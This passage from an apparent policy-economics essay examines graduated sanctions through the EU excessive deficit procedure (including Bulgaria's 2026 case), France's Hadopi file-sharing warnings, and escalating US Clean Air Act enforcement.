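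Franchino compared deficits in years with and without the procedure. The Council declared a deficit excessive 52 times between 1994 and 2019, and only Estonia and Luxembourg avoided the procedure. The procedure lasted four years on average, and ten in Spain. A government that was under scrutiny for the whole year in which it drafted its budget ran a deficit about 0.56% of GDP lower than it otherwise would have, a difference equal to nearly a fifth of the 3% limit.

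The two studies agree fairly well. In the working paper, the Council recommended an average improvement of about 0.86% of GDP. If governments deliver 65% of that, the improvement is 0.56% of GDP, the same as Franchino's figure. The match is partly luck, because the studies cover different countries and measure the budget differently, but it makes it unlikely that either result is due only to the method used.

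The response was slow. In another test, Franchino matched countries under the procedure with countries that had the same record of supervision over the previous two years. Deficits did not differ in the first year, but after four to five years, euro-area governments under the procedure had deficits that were lower than those of their matches by 1.7% to 2.8% of GDP. Governments know the 3% limit well and supply the budget figures themselves, so they can learn little about the rule or the breach from a warning. They do learn from the recommendation what number the other ministers will accept, and this may be the main information effect.

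### Markets, bailouts and deficits that would have fallen anyway

Almost every country with a deficit above 3% of GDP ends up in the EU's excessive deficit procedure, which makes it hard to know what these countries would have done without it. A government may cut its deficit because lenders are nervous, because a bailout requires the cut, or because it thinks the deficit is too big.

Bailouts are the easiest of these to rule out as the main explanation. Cyprus, Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain all received emergency loans during the crisis, on condition that they cut their deficits. De Jong and Gilbert found that these countries made large cuts, but the size of the cuts had little relation to what was recommended. The close link between recommended and actual cuts comes from the other countries. When Franchino left out the countries that received assistance, the estimated effect of the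 procedure rose from 0.56% to 0.66% of GDP.

Pressure from lenders explains little either. When De Jong and Gilbert added the change in each country's borrowing costs relative to Germany's, the estimated effect of a recommendation fell only from 0.81 to 0.80. In the latest figures for each year, a rise of one percentage point in these relative borrowing costs went with a budget improvement of only about 0.06% of GDP.

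The possibility that governments would have cut large deficits anyway is harder to address. De Jong and Gilbert let governments react differently to deficits above 3% and still found that recommendations had a strong effect. They concede, though, that most governments would eventually correct a large deficit, so the procedure may partly just bring cuts forward. To address the same objection, Franchino extended the data back to the early 1970s, before the procedure existed, and found a similar reduction of 0.55% of GDP. But because countries enter and leave the procedure at different times, Franchino could not run the usual check that supervised and unsupervised countries were on similar paths beforehand.

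The recommendations may also reflect what governments already intended to do. The Commission negotiates with governments, and a target that a finance minister has agreed to in advance is easy to meet. De Jong and Gilbert repeated the analysis using only the first version of each recommendation, which excluded revisions made when a country was about to miss its target, and the results barely changed. But a first version can also be a compromise. The evidence supports a real effect, but 0.8 is probably near the upper limit of the procedure's own effect.

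### Fear of the fine and the temptation to report good news

De Jong and Gilbert explain the response with a model in which the government chooses its policy to keep the following loss as small as possible:

Loss = (α/2)(A − A\*)² + p × S + (θ/2)(R − A)²

A is the budget improvement the government actually makes, A\* is the improvement it would have made without any rules, and R is the improvement it reports. The first term is the political pain of cutting more than it wants to. The second term contains p, the chance of a sanction, which falls as the reported improvement approaches the recommendation, and S, the size of the sanction. The third term is the damage to the government's reputation if its reported figures turn out to be wrong. α and θ are the weights on political pain and reputation, respectively.

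When the chance of a sanction lies between zero and certainty, the government's best choice is

A = (αA\* + θR) / (α + θ)

so what it does is a weighted average of what it wants to do and what it reports. Suppose it wants to do nothing, reports an improvement of 1% of GDP, and gives equal weight to political pain and reputation. It then improves the budget by 0.5%. If misreporting had no cost, θ would be zero and the government would do exactly what it had wanted all along. The threat of a fine would then change only the reports.

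According to De Jong, the Commission's forecasts, which depend on information from governments, were too optimistic for euro-area countries whose deficits threatened to exceed 3%. The bias did not appear for countries outside the euro, which cannot be fined. This is the best evidence that governments responded to the threat of a fine at all, and it suggests that they did so partly by making the numbers look better.

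In the model, governments respond to the threat of a fine but not to the procedure itself, so a government that is sure it will never pay a fine would ignore the recommendation. Yet governments kept responding after 2003. Either they still thought a fine was possible, or the procedure hurt them in some way that the model leaves out.

### Countries outside the euro

If the fine drives the response, members outside the euro should respond less than euro-area governments. Franchino found almost no difference, with the procedure lowering deficits by 0.57% of GDP in the euro area and by 0.56% across all the countries studied. De Jong and Gilbert also extended their analysis to the whole EU and judged the results comparable to those for the euro area, although one of their estimates fell from 0.87 to 0.67.

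This comparison is weaker than it looks because the estimate for countries outside the euro alone, 0.53% of GDP, is too imprecise to be statistically significant. The data are consistent with these countries having responded much less than the euro area, or somewhat more.

The other problem is that many of these countries had something else to lose. A country that wants to adopt the euro must first get out of the procedure, and exclusion from the euro is a far bigger penalty than a fine of 0.2% of GDP. Most could also lose Cohesion Fund money. Franchino suggests that wanting to join the euro may explain why they behaved like members. Britain would be a cleaner test, since it could not be fined, could not lose Cohesion Fund money under these rules and did not plan to join the euro. It cut its deficit substantially while under the procedure from 2008 to 2017, but its government had promised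 voters deep spending cuts for domestic reasons.

### Behaviour after the threats lapsed

Franchino also estimated the effect of the procedure separately for each period between reforms. The table gives the change in the deficit, as a percentage of GDP, for a full year under scrutiny. A negative number means a lower deficit, and an asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| Period | Euro area | Outside the euro |
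|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | (no euro yet) | −0.71 |
| 1997–2004 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| 2005–2011 | −0.80* | +0.24 |
| 2012–2019 | −0.41 | −1.26* |

The effect in the euro area was larger after the 2003 retreat than before it, though it should have shrunk if the threat had collapsed. The differences between periods are not statistically significant, so it is safe to conclude only that the retreat did not visibly weaken the procedure.

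De Jong and Gilbert found similar evidence when they split their data at the financial crisis. Governments followed recommendations at least as closely before 2009 as afterwards. By their count, euro-area countries received their first recommendations in 2003, so most of the targets in the earlier period applied after ministers had let France and Germany off. The 2011 reform made sanctions easier to adopt, yet actual budgets did not follow recommendations more closely after the crisis. Forecasts did, but this may be because governments had a new duty to submit draft budgets earlier.

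Finance ministers may never have expected to fine each other. If so, they learned nothing from the events of 2003 and had no reason to change their behaviour. That would still count against the threat effect, because governments would have responded to the procedure without believing in the fine.

There is no comparable evidence for 2016. De Jong and Gilbert's data end in 2017 at the latest, and Franchino's last period runs from 2012 to 2019, so it mixes the years before and after Spain and Portugal escaped fines. Several large deficits were also shrinking then because the economy was recovering. A study could compare budgets from 2017 to 2019 with earlier ones, but a change would be hard to detect because few countries were still under the procedure.

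### What the earlier steps cost a government

The Council's decision may hurt a government even if no fine follows. Diaz Kalan, Popescu and Reynaud (2018), in *Thou Shalt Not Breach*, examined the decision's effect on borrowing costs. For each EU country from 1999 to 2016, they calculated the spread, which is the interest rate on its ten-year bonds minus the American rate. The spread is a common measure of how risky lenders think a government is. In estimating the effect, they allowed for growth, inflation, debt, the deficit and nervousness in financial markets.

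Countries under the procedure paid 50 to 150 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more to borrow than other countries. The main estimate was 62 basis points, and the estimate for euro-area countries was 85. For the years before 2009 it was 53, so the debt crisis does not explain the difference. When Diaz Kalan and colleagues replaced the procedure in their calculations with a marker for deficits above 3%, the effect disappeared. Lenders apparently reacted more to the Council's decision, or to whatever had led to it, than to a deficit above 3%.

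If the procedure causes these higher rates, it costs more than the fines. A government that borrows 10% of GDP in one year at an extra 62 basis points pays an extra 0.062% of GDP in interest each year. Over ten years that adds up to 0.62% of GDP, more than the maximum fine under the old rules. The next year's borrowing also carries extra interest if the country is still under the procedure.

The procedure may not cause all of it. Diaz Kalan and colleagues cite an earlier study of daily and weekly data from 2002, when the first cases arose, which found that announcements moved interest rate spreads only briefly and by at most 5 to 10 basis points. Annual data cannot separate the effect of an announcement from that of other bad news in the same year. Lenders may also have learned something from the Commission's forecasts, or disliked the uncertainty of a complicated political process. Diaz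 Kalan and colleagues list these explanations without choosing between them, and add that the procedure might force cuts that harm growth and so make a government's debts look riskier.

Higher borrowing costs do not seem to be the main reason that governments respond, whatever the true size of those costs. If a rise of one percentage point in borrowing costs goes with a budget improvement of 0.06% of GDP, a rise of 62 basis points would produce an improvement of only about 0.04%, less than a tenth of the effect that Franchino found.

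Franchino's explanation is political. A finding by other countries' finance ministers gives newspapers and opposition parties an official reason to call the government irresponsible, and voters who might have enjoyed the extra spending may punish the government instead. Finance ministers also have to face their colleagues in the Council, and they can use the procedure at home to argue against ministers who want to spend more. The results on elections weakly support this explanation. Governments normally let deficits grow as an election approaches, but the pattern is less certain for those under scrutiny. The analysis does not measure press coverage or lost votes, so the political effect is inferred from the failure of the other explanations.

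De Jong and Gilbert found some evidence that governments followed medium-sized recommendations best. Governments could dismiss small ones as measurement error, and large ones were too painful to carry out in full. The pattern was weaker without the countries that had bailouts, which had received most of the large recommendations.

### Bulgaria and Hungary in 2026

Bulgaria joined the euro in January 2026. By the summer, the Commission was forecasting a deficit of 4.1% of GDP for the year. On 10 July the Council opened an excessive deficit procedure under Article 126(6) of the EU treaty (Council of the EU, *Council Decision on the existence of an excessive deficit in Bulgaria*, 2026). According to BTA's *EU Council Confirms Excessive Deficit Procedure for Bulgaria*, the Council told the government to limit the growth of net spending, which excludes interest payments and some other items, to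 4.2% in 2026 and to between 3.2% and 3.4% a year until 2029. The government had until 15 October to act.

On 24 November the Commission asked the Council to find that Bulgaria had taken no effective action. Fakti's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria* reports that the Commission expected net spending to rise by 10.7%, an overshoot worth 2.3% of GDP, and the deficit to reach 5%. The Commission made the same request about Hungary. Five months earlier, The Brussels Times' *EU flags Bulgaria's budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal scrutiny* had listed Hungary among nine countries whose procedures were on hold because the Commission thought they were doing enough.

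Bulgaria now faces a fine, unlike Hungary, which is outside the euro. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, said the finding would bring Bulgaria a fine of up to 0.02% of GDP, according to BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance with Excessive Deficit*. That would be about 25 million euros for an economy of roughly 125 billion. The Commission's published proposal gives no amount. Under the old formula, a deficit of 5% could have brought a fine of 500 million euros, twenty times as much.

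The finance ministers meet on 11 December to decide whether Bulgaria has failed to act. If they agree that it has, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine, which the ministers can stop only with a qualified majority against it, according to Fakti's *EC recommends a fine for Bulgaria over excessive deficit*. Many other reports describe the December meeting as the vote on the fine itself. Spain and Portugal avoided fines at the recommendation stage in 2016, when the Commission chose not to ask for one.

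Bulgaria's overspending in 2026 does not show that the early steps failed to deter. The country had no stable parliamentary majority until May, and its parliament adopted the 2026 budget on 24 July, two weeks after the Council's decision. The finance ministry says its draft 2027 budget contains savings that will make up for the overshoot. But the Commission expects the deficit to fall to 4% in 2027 and then rise to 4.8% in 2028.

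The reactions in Sofia fit Franchino's account of political costs better than an explanation based on fear of the fine. Fakti reports that GERB-SDS, an opposition party, called the recommendation a sign of lost confidence in the government. The co-chairman of another, Democratic Bulgaria, said the problem went beyond the size of the fine because a euro-area country was failing to keep its commitments. The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC's proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rumen Radev called the proposed fine unfair because other countries under the procedure were also failing to reduce their deficits.

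Continued failure could also cost Bulgaria its payments from EU funds, which would probably hurt far more than the 25 million euro fine. Aleksandar Pulev, the deputy prime minister, said in Fakti's *Pulev* that this risk existed in theory but that Europe's attitude in practice was quite different. The government therefore treats the chance of losing the funds as close to zero, at least in public. Pulev also promised to do everything possible to avoid the fine, which may be getting more attention because ministers find it easier to believe.

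Bulgaria and Hungary reached the same step of the procedure in the same month, but only Bulgaria can be fined. A sharper correction in Bulgaria would suggest that the fine matters, but two countries are too few to show it, and Hungary could also lose EU money. A better test would use the other governments under the procedure. Of those on the June list, Belgium, France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia and Finland use the euro, while Poland and Romania do not. If ministers fine Bulgaria and the threat of a fine works, the euro countries should tighten their budgets more than Poland and Romania over the next year or two. France and Italy may still doubt that the Council would treat a large founding member the same way as a small country that joined the euro this year.

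## French warnings to file-sharers and the internet ban

In 2009 France passed a law to reduce the illegal sharing of music and films online. After two warnings, a judge could suspend a subscriber's internet access. People call both the law and the agency that ran the scheme Hadopi, after the agency's initials. In 2013 the government abolished the suspension for people in the warning scheme but kept sending the warnings. The EU has reduced the fine in its budget procedure but never removed it, so the French case is a more direct test of whether the final penalty matters.

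### From the first email to the judge

The scheme covered only peer-to-peer networks, where users copy files directly from one another's computers. Anyone who joins such a network can see the internet addresses of the computers that offer a file. Music and film companies hired a firm in Nantes, Trident Media Guard, to collect these addresses. According to Edition Multimédi@ (2017), a French trade newsletter, they sent Hadopi about 50,000 reports a day. Hadopi then asked internet providers for the subscribers' names and took up to three steps:

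1. It emailed the subscriber a warning.
2. If it caught the same subscriber again within six months, it sent a second email and a registered letter.
3. If it caught the subscriber again within a year of the second warning, it could refer the case to a prosecutor, who decided whether to take it to court.

The offence was "gross negligence", meaning the subscriber had failed to secure the connection against illegal use. A judge could impose a fine of up to €1,500 and suspend the subscriber's access for up to a month. The original bill let the agency impose penalties itself, but in June 2009 the Constitutional Council required a judge to impose them. The scheme became law in its final form that October. The first warnings went out on 1 October 2010, according to a government answer in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

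### The one suspension a court ordered

On 3 June 2013 a court in Montreuil, near Paris, fined a subscriber €600 and suspended his internet access for 15 days. In *Illegal Downloading*, a legal note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Blocman (2013) wrote that France had "implemented" the suspension penalty only this once, after more than two million messages to subscribers. The government abolished the suspension penalty by decree on 8 July.

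The subscriber probably never lost his connection, although accounts differ. The culture ministry's announcement of the repeal, *Publication du décret supprimant la peine complémentaire de la suspension d'accès*, mentioned only that a court had pronounced a suspension. Moody's *French Farce* (2013) relays a report by the French news site PC INpact that the law changed before anyone could carry out the sentence. Under French law, a milder penalty generally also benefits people already convicted under the harsher one. TorrentFreak's *Three Strikes and You're Still In* (2013) instead describes the two-week suspension as if it had already happened and the repeal as too late to help him. That article appeared on the day the ministry published the decree, two months before Moody's, and may simply have been describing the court's sentence. Enforcement would have been awkward anyway, because the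 suspension could not affect email, as Techdirt's *First French File-Sharer Sentenced To Disconnection Under Hadopi* (2013) noted.

As part of its case for the repeal, the government told the Assemblée nationale that, according to an official review, the scheme worked more by teaching people through warnings than by threatening a severe penalty. A fine of up to €1,500 remained, and courts could still suspend internet access for up to a year in prosecutions for copyright infringement itself, a more serious offence.

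### Music sales rose before anyone received a warning

Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales followed the same trend as the others until March 2009. From then on, France sold on average 22.5% more single tracks and 25% more albums than the other countries' sales would have predicted. For the four largest record companies, that meant about 90,000 extra tracks a week.

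The gain began when the bill reached the National Assembly and Google searches for "Hadopi" jumped. The law took effect seven months later, and the first warnings came about a year after that, so warnings and penalties cannot have started the gain. The threat of them could have, because newspapers were discussing a bill that would let an agency punish repeat offenders without a judge. People may also have learned from the debate that sharing was illegal, or where to buy music. Danaher and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of education from the effect of the threatened sanctions.

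They tested their result by comparing types of music. Sales of rap and hip-hop, the most pirated types, rose by about 30%. Rock and pop rose by 17%, and classical, jazz, folk and Christian music by 7%. A fall in piracy would produce this order, but the estimates are so imprecise that the differences could be due to chance. The study also covers only one country with such a law, and omits CDs, which still made up most French music sales.

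Rebecca Giblin, an Australian copyright scholar, offers another explanation for the French gain. Techdirt, a site hostile to these schemes, reports in *Does The 'Three Strikes' Approach Work, In Any Sense?* that she found French iTunes sales followed searches for "iPhone" much more closely than searches for "Hadopi". Danaher and colleagues had checked for this. The number of Apple mobile devices in France grew by 481% between 2008 and 2010, against an average of 586% in the other countries. But Spain and Belgium, the two smallest iTunes markets, raise that average, and the number of devices grew faster in France than in Germany, Italy or Britain. On the other hand, Spain had by far the fastest growth in devices, and its iTunes sales did no better than its neighbours'. New iPhones may explain part of the French gain, but probably not all of it.

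The record industry had an interest in the result. The four companies supplied the data, and the IFPI, the industry's international trade body, paid Danaher to present the findings to it and write a non-technical version. A study by Insee, the French statistics office, points in the same direction, finding that the law seems to have raised the share of cinema tickets sold for American films, which people pirate more than French ones.

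### A survey of people who shared

Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, begin with a model of someone deciding whether to share files. For a person who would stop after the first warning, the value of being able to share is

V = u_N / r + (u − u_N) / (r + kP)

Here u is the yearly benefit of getting music and films with file-sharing, u_N is the benefit from other sources alone, r is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and kP is the yearly chance of a warning as the person sees it. Without sharing, the value is u_N / r, so the second term is the gain from sharing. If sharing adds €100 a year to the benefit and r is 5%, the gain is €1,000 when the chance of a warning is 5%, and €200 when it is 45%. Both figures are above zero, so even a high risk of detection does not stop the person from starting. The first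 warning carries no penalty, and the person can stop once it arrives.

A warned file-sharer stops if the yearly benefit of sharing is less than the expected fine. With a 5% yearly chance of a €1,500 fine, the expected fine is €75 a year, too little to stop someone who values sharing at €100 a year. The actual chance of a fine was far lower than 5%. Arnold and colleagues report that by December 2013 Hadopi had sent about 2.4 million first warnings, and only 54 cases had led to legal action.

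A survey of 2,000 French internet users in May 2012 tested the model. Among respondents, 22% used peer-to-peer networks illegally and 30% used unmonitored sources such as download sites. On average, they put the chance of detection at 36%. In the simplest analysis, a person who put the risk ten percentage points higher was only about one percentage point less likely to use peer-to-peer networks.

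That figure may be misleading, because people who share files without being caught learn that the risk is low. To correct for this, Arnold and colleagues used the mistaken belief that Hadopi monitored file swapping on USB sticks and hard drives, which they assumed raised people's fear of detection without otherwise affecting their behaviour. With this correction, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that the law had no substantial deterrent effect.

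The corrected estimate was larger, about five points for every ten, but so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or quite strong. A standard test showed no clear need for the correction, which favours the small original estimate. Another of their results does suggest deterrence, since people who wrongly believed that Hadopi monitored download sites were significantly less likely to use them. However, this may be because users of those sites were more likely to know that Hadopi didn't monitor them.

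Arnold and colleagues attribute the rise in iTunes sales to publicity and education. Their survey cannot confirm this, because it compares people with different beliefs three years later, when the whole country had heard of the law. Both studies could be right if the 2009 debate made a minority of sharers start buying music, while how much the remaining sharers feared the law mattered little.

### Moving to sources that nobody monitored

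A sharer could escape the warnings without giving up piracy by switching to streaming or download sites. According to a question in the Assemblée nationale, researchers at the University of Rennes found that barely 15% of peer-to-peer users had stopped for good in the months after the law passed, while the total number of pirates had grown by 3%. According to another question there, the same survey found that 20% of people who consumed music or video online used unmonitored sites, against 14% who used sharing networks. Horten (2015), in *Giblin(2014) Evaluating Graduated Response*, quotes a passage from Giblin saying that the telecoms company France Telecom saw a sharp rise in streaming and encrypted traffic soon after the law took effect. Some of that growth would have happened anyway as streaming services improved.

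Arnold and colleagues found no sign across their whole sample that people had switched from peer-to-peer networks to other sources. But among people with many friends who pirated, those who used download sites were less likely to use peer-to-peer networks. The researchers conclude that well-informed users had moved to sources that Hadopi did not monitor. A single survey cannot show people moving between sources, and the estimate for this group is imprecise, but the explanation is plausible because friends can tell each other about alternatives.

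If that explanation is right, the warning taught some people how to avoid the next one, and this information effect reduced detected breaches more than it reduced piracy.

### Why 95% is the wrong figure to celebrate

After 17 months of warnings, Hadopi reported that 95% of the people it had warned once needed no further action. The figure is based on records of 755,015 subscribers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *For online piracy, 'three strikes' works, says HADOPI*. It counts people whom Hadopi did not catch again, many of whom may have carried on sharing files, so it does not show that warnings made nearly everyone stop.

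Suppose Hadopi warns 1,000 people, all of them ignore the warning, and each has a 5% chance of being caught in any year. After a year, Hadopi would have caught about 50 of them again. The other 950, or 95%, would look like successes although nobody had changed their behaviour. The six-month limit for a second warning raises this apparent success rate further, as the table shows for people who carry on as before.

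| Yearly chance of detection | Not caught again within six months | Not caught again within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 90% |
| 20% | 89.4% | 80% |
| 50% | 70.7% | 50% |

The true chance was probably close to the one in the second row. In the survey by Arnold and colleagues, about 20 months after warnings began, the number of people with a warning equalled 16.4% of peer-to-peer users, or about 10% a year at a steady rate. At that rate, about 95% of people warned once would have escaped a second warning within six months even if they had all ignored the first. The calculation is rough, since heavy sharers were more likely to be caught both times, but the agency's figure is what we would expect if the warnings had no effect.

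Jean Berbinau, a former member of Hadopi's board, and the economist Patrick Waelbroeck explained why Hadopi so rarely detected the same subscriber again. According to Edition Multimédi@, rights holders reported a random selection of addresses each day, and Hadopi then chose at random from those reports. It followed up one detected address in 35 in 2012 and one in six in 2015. Internet providers also could not always identify the subscriber. Berbinau and Waelbroeck wanted Hadopi to concentrate on the heaviest sharers, but Arnold and colleagues note that the law required random monitoring and did not allow Hadopi to target people it had already warned.

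Because the selection was random, the subscribers Hadopi left out could have served as a control group. If providers had also identified some of them, researchers could have compared how often trackers later detected each group, much as in the letter experiments in California.

Giblin (2014) drew a harsher conclusion from the numbers of notices. *Evaluating Graduated Response* examines the laws of France, New Zealand, Taiwan, South Korea and Britain, whose scheme had not yet started, and private arrangements in Ireland and the United States. She asked whether they reduced infringement, enlarged the legal market or encouraged a wider range of work. According to Techdirt's summary, she found little persuasive evidence of any of these and thought French infringement might even have increased between first and second notices. In New Zealand, every case concerned music by international stars,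 so local artists gained no visible protection.

Hadopi's better evidence came from the third step. Only 6% of people who received a first notice contacted the agency, against 71% of those who received a third, and most of them promised to secure their connection or stop sharing. The prospect of prosecution evidently got people's attention. But the third notice also invited subscribers to reply within 15 days, which may explain some of the increase, and the promises don't prove that the sharing stopped.

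### File-sharing after the ban ended

The available figures show that illegal file-sharing fell after France repealed the internet ban in July 2013. If fear of the ban had been keeping people from sharing, sharing should have risen. In the 2012 survey, 22% of respondents used peer-to-peer networks illegally. A study from April 2016, cited by Edition Multimédi@, found that about one internet user in eight did so for films and television. By 2026 the regulator's figure for peer-to-peer piracy was 2%, according to Boursorama's *Piratage en ligne*. These surveys used different methods, but they make a large rise after the repeal unlikely.

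The warnings provide a second check. The counts in the table come from LSE, the Assemblée nationale and Hadopi (2018), and the second row covers the months before and after the repeal.

| Period | First warnings | First warnings per month | Second warnings | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 to September 2012 | 1,150,000 | 48,000 | 102,854 | 8.9% |
| September 2012 to January 2014 | 1,490,000 | 93,000 | 168,000 | 11.3% |
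| November 2017 to October 2018 | 1,338,334 | 112,000 | 131,316 | 9.8% |

Hadopi sent first warnings more than twice as fast in 2017–2018 as in its first two years, although fewer people were using file-sharing networks. Anyone who kept sharing therefore faced a higher risk of a second warning. Yet the share of warned users who received a second stayed at about a tenth. It should have risen well above that if the repeal of the internet ban had encouraged people to ignore the first warning.

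The repeal is a limited test because it removed only part of the threat, leaving the fine in place, and because a court had ordered the suspension just once. Streaming was also drawing people away from peer-to-peer networks throughout, which could have hidden a modest rise in file-sharing. Still, whatever was reducing file-sharing continued after the repeal, and nothing in these figures suggests that the ban had been preventing a large amount of it.

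Piracy as a whole declined much less. About a quarter of French internet users still consumed cultural or sports content illegally in 2026, a fairly stable share, according to Satellifacts' *Arcom : derrière la stabilité de la consommation illégale de contenus sur internet* (2026). Legouge's *La fréquentation des sites pirates chute de 70 %* (2026) reports that visits to pirate sites, which the regulator has been blocking, fell by 70% while illegal internet television grew.

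### The courts and the remaining penalty

Penalties remained rare after the repeal. From 2010 to 2025 the scheme produced more than 12 million first warnings and fewer than 15,000 referrals to prosecutors, about one for every 800 warnings, according to Univers Freebox's *Piratage : le modèle Hadopi presque enterré par le Conseil d'État*. In a later annual report, Hadopi asked for the power to settle cases out of court with a fine. That would have added a cheap and credible penalty between the warnings and a trial.

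Arcom, the French broadcasting and internet regulator, took over the scheme in 2022. It sent 79,188 first warnings in 2025, 36% fewer than the year before, and referred 1,338 cases to prosecutors. By then the scheme was also in legal trouble over privacy. Clubic's *Le système anti-piratage de l'ARCOM, héritier d'Hadopi, déclaré illégal* (2026) describes two conditions that the EU Court of Justice set on 30 April 2024. Internet providers must store IP addresses separately from other customer data, and the regulator needs permission from a judge or independent body before it identifies the same person for a third time.

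The French decree met neither condition. On 30 April 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ordered the government to repeal the provisions at fault. The government had still not done so by September, when four associations asked the court to force it to act, according to Musset's *Piratage : le gouvernement laisse traîner une décision de justice* (2026).

The ruling leaves the first two warnings in place but makes it very difficult to send a case to a prosecutor. Univers Freebox reports that one option for Arcom is to keep the warnings and give up penalties. That would be a cleaner test of the information effect than the 2013 repeal, which left a fine in place. But a change in behaviour would be hard to detect, because only 2% of users still share files this way and the number of warnings is already falling for other reasons.

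## Rising scrutiny of polluting plants in the United States

A factory that breaks American air-pollution rules can expect more inspections, bigger fines and an official label as a serious offender, whereas a French file-sharer who ignored a warning usually heard nothing more. The EPA and its partner state agencies use these intermediate steps regularly, so the case shows what graduated sanctions can do when the steps before the last one have consequences. Researchers first studied it to explain why plants obeyed the rules at all.

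### Harrington's puzzle

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that American plants seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators seldom punished the violations they found and the penalties were small. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of the research, repeats his figures for Connecticut. In an average year the state knew of about 800 violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases, and the average penalty was $221. That is less than $6 per known violation, far too little to persuade a plant to buy pollution controls.

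Harrington's answer was that a plant has more to lose than the fine. In his model, the regulator sorts plants into two groups according to their records:

- In the good group, inspections are rare and the fine is small or zero. If an inspector finds a violation, the plant moves to the bad group.
- In the bad group, inspections are frequent and fines are heavy. A plant that passes an inspection has a chance of returning to the good group.

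A plant in the bad group that complies therefore avoids the heavy fine and may also return to lenient treatment. The formula for L in the first section left out the reward of returning to lenient treatment because it covered only moves up the ladder. Economists call this extra incentive "leverage" because the regulator gets more compliance from a fine than the size of the fine would suggest.

### A worked example

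Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, illustrate how leverage works with the numbers they chose for a laboratory test. Complying costs a firm 200 per period. A firm in the good group faces a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while a firm in the bad group faces a 50% chance and a fine of 300. A firm that passes an inspection in the bad group has a 90% chance of returning to the good one. Costs in the next period count for 90% as much as costs now.

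Suppose first that the regulator always treats every firm as harshly as the bad group. The expected fine is half of 300, or 150. That is less than 200, so no firm complies.

With two groups, the firm has to compare whole strategies. The table gives the expected cost of each, now and in all later periods.

| Strategy | Starting in the good group | Starting in the bad group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
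| Never comply | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Violate in the good group, comply in the bad group | 599 | 877 |

The last strategy is the cheapest whichever group the firm starts in. For a firm in the bad group, complying costs 50 more than the expected fine, but it brings a 45% chance of returning to the good group, where future costs are nearly 280 lower. That chance is worth about 112 after discounting, so the firm complies.

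In the long run, about 31% of firms are in the bad group at any time, and those firms comply. The regulator inspects 29% of firms per period instead of 50% and collects an average of 7 per firm in fines instead of 150. In this model, every firm that could receive the fine of 300 complies, so the fine deters even though no firm ever pays it.

The threat of the heavy fine deters firms only if they expect the regulator to impose it. If they expected it to fine only half of the violators it caught in the bad group, the expected fine would fall to 75 and they would violate there too. Firms must also have a good chance of leaving the bad group after a clean inspection. If that chance fell from 90% to 10%, complying would no longer save them money.

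### Laboratory tests and rival explanations

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play versions of this game with different compliance costs and chances of return. With the numbers above, the model predicts that nobody complies in the good group and everybody does in the bad one. The actual compliance rates were 11% and 63%. An earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues, which used neutral words instead of "comply" and "violate", found rates of 12% and 75%.

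As the model predicts, students also violated more when compliance cost more and when they had a smaller chance of returning to the more lenient group, but their behaviour changed gradually instead of switching at the predicted points. Cason and Gangadharan explain this by assuming that people choose the more profitable option more often, though not every time. The mistakes roughly cancel out, so if the compliance rates of 11% and 63% held in the long run, total compliance would be about 31%, the same as in the model.

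The experiment is weaker evidence about real plants, because the students knew the exact odds and plant managers do not. But there is some evidence from the field. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills in which regulators inspected mills more often for one or two quarters after finding a violation. Another study, of Canadian petroleum storage sites, found that inspections deterred later violations, though only slightly.

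Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objected that Harrington's result relies heavily on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. The result may not hold when firms differ in ways the regulator can't see.

Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggested a different explanation for the puzzle, that a regulator may tolerate violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. Say a firm has two plants, compliance costs 15 at each, and the largest possible fine is 10 per plant. If the regulator fines every violation, the firm violates at both plants and pays 20. If the regulator offers to ignore one plant as long as the other complies, the firm accepts and pays 15, and compliance rises from neither plant to one. The same offer reduces compliance if the firm's costs are below 10 per plant, because it would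 otherwise have complied at both. In both models the regulator lets off known violators, so an outsider cannot tell from a low rate of punishment which one applies.

### The steps under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act and its amendments limit what industrial plants may emit. The enforcement ladder has five main steps:

1. Inspectors visit plants or test their emissions. Plants also report some of their own violations.
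2. The agency issues a notice of violation. The plant becomes a violator and faces more inspections until it has fixed the problem.
3. If the violation is serious or the plant is a repeat offender, the agency can name it a high-priority violator. This brings still more inspections, higher fines, and deadlines for both the plant and the agency.
4. The agency fines the plant. It can do this at either level of violation, but the fines are much larger for high-priority violators.
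5. The agency refers the case for civil or criminal action in court.

A penalty large enough to close the plant would be a further step, but the EPA has good reason to avoid it. Blundell and colleagues point out that bankruptcy law, legal caps and politics limit the size of fines, and that closing plants for small breaches would undermine support for the agency.

A Texas oil refinery went through most of these steps. In 2011 a worker closed a valve that should have stayed open, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other pollutants. The refinery became a high-priority violator. In 2012 it had another small release, of a type that had occurred there before, and the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery left high-priority status in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

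Blundell and colleagues collected records from 2007 to 2013 for 107,705 plants in the seven most polluting industries. The table, from the 2019 version of their study, shows what happened in an average quarter.

| | In compliance | Ordinary violator | High-priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| Average fine, counting plants that paid nothing | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
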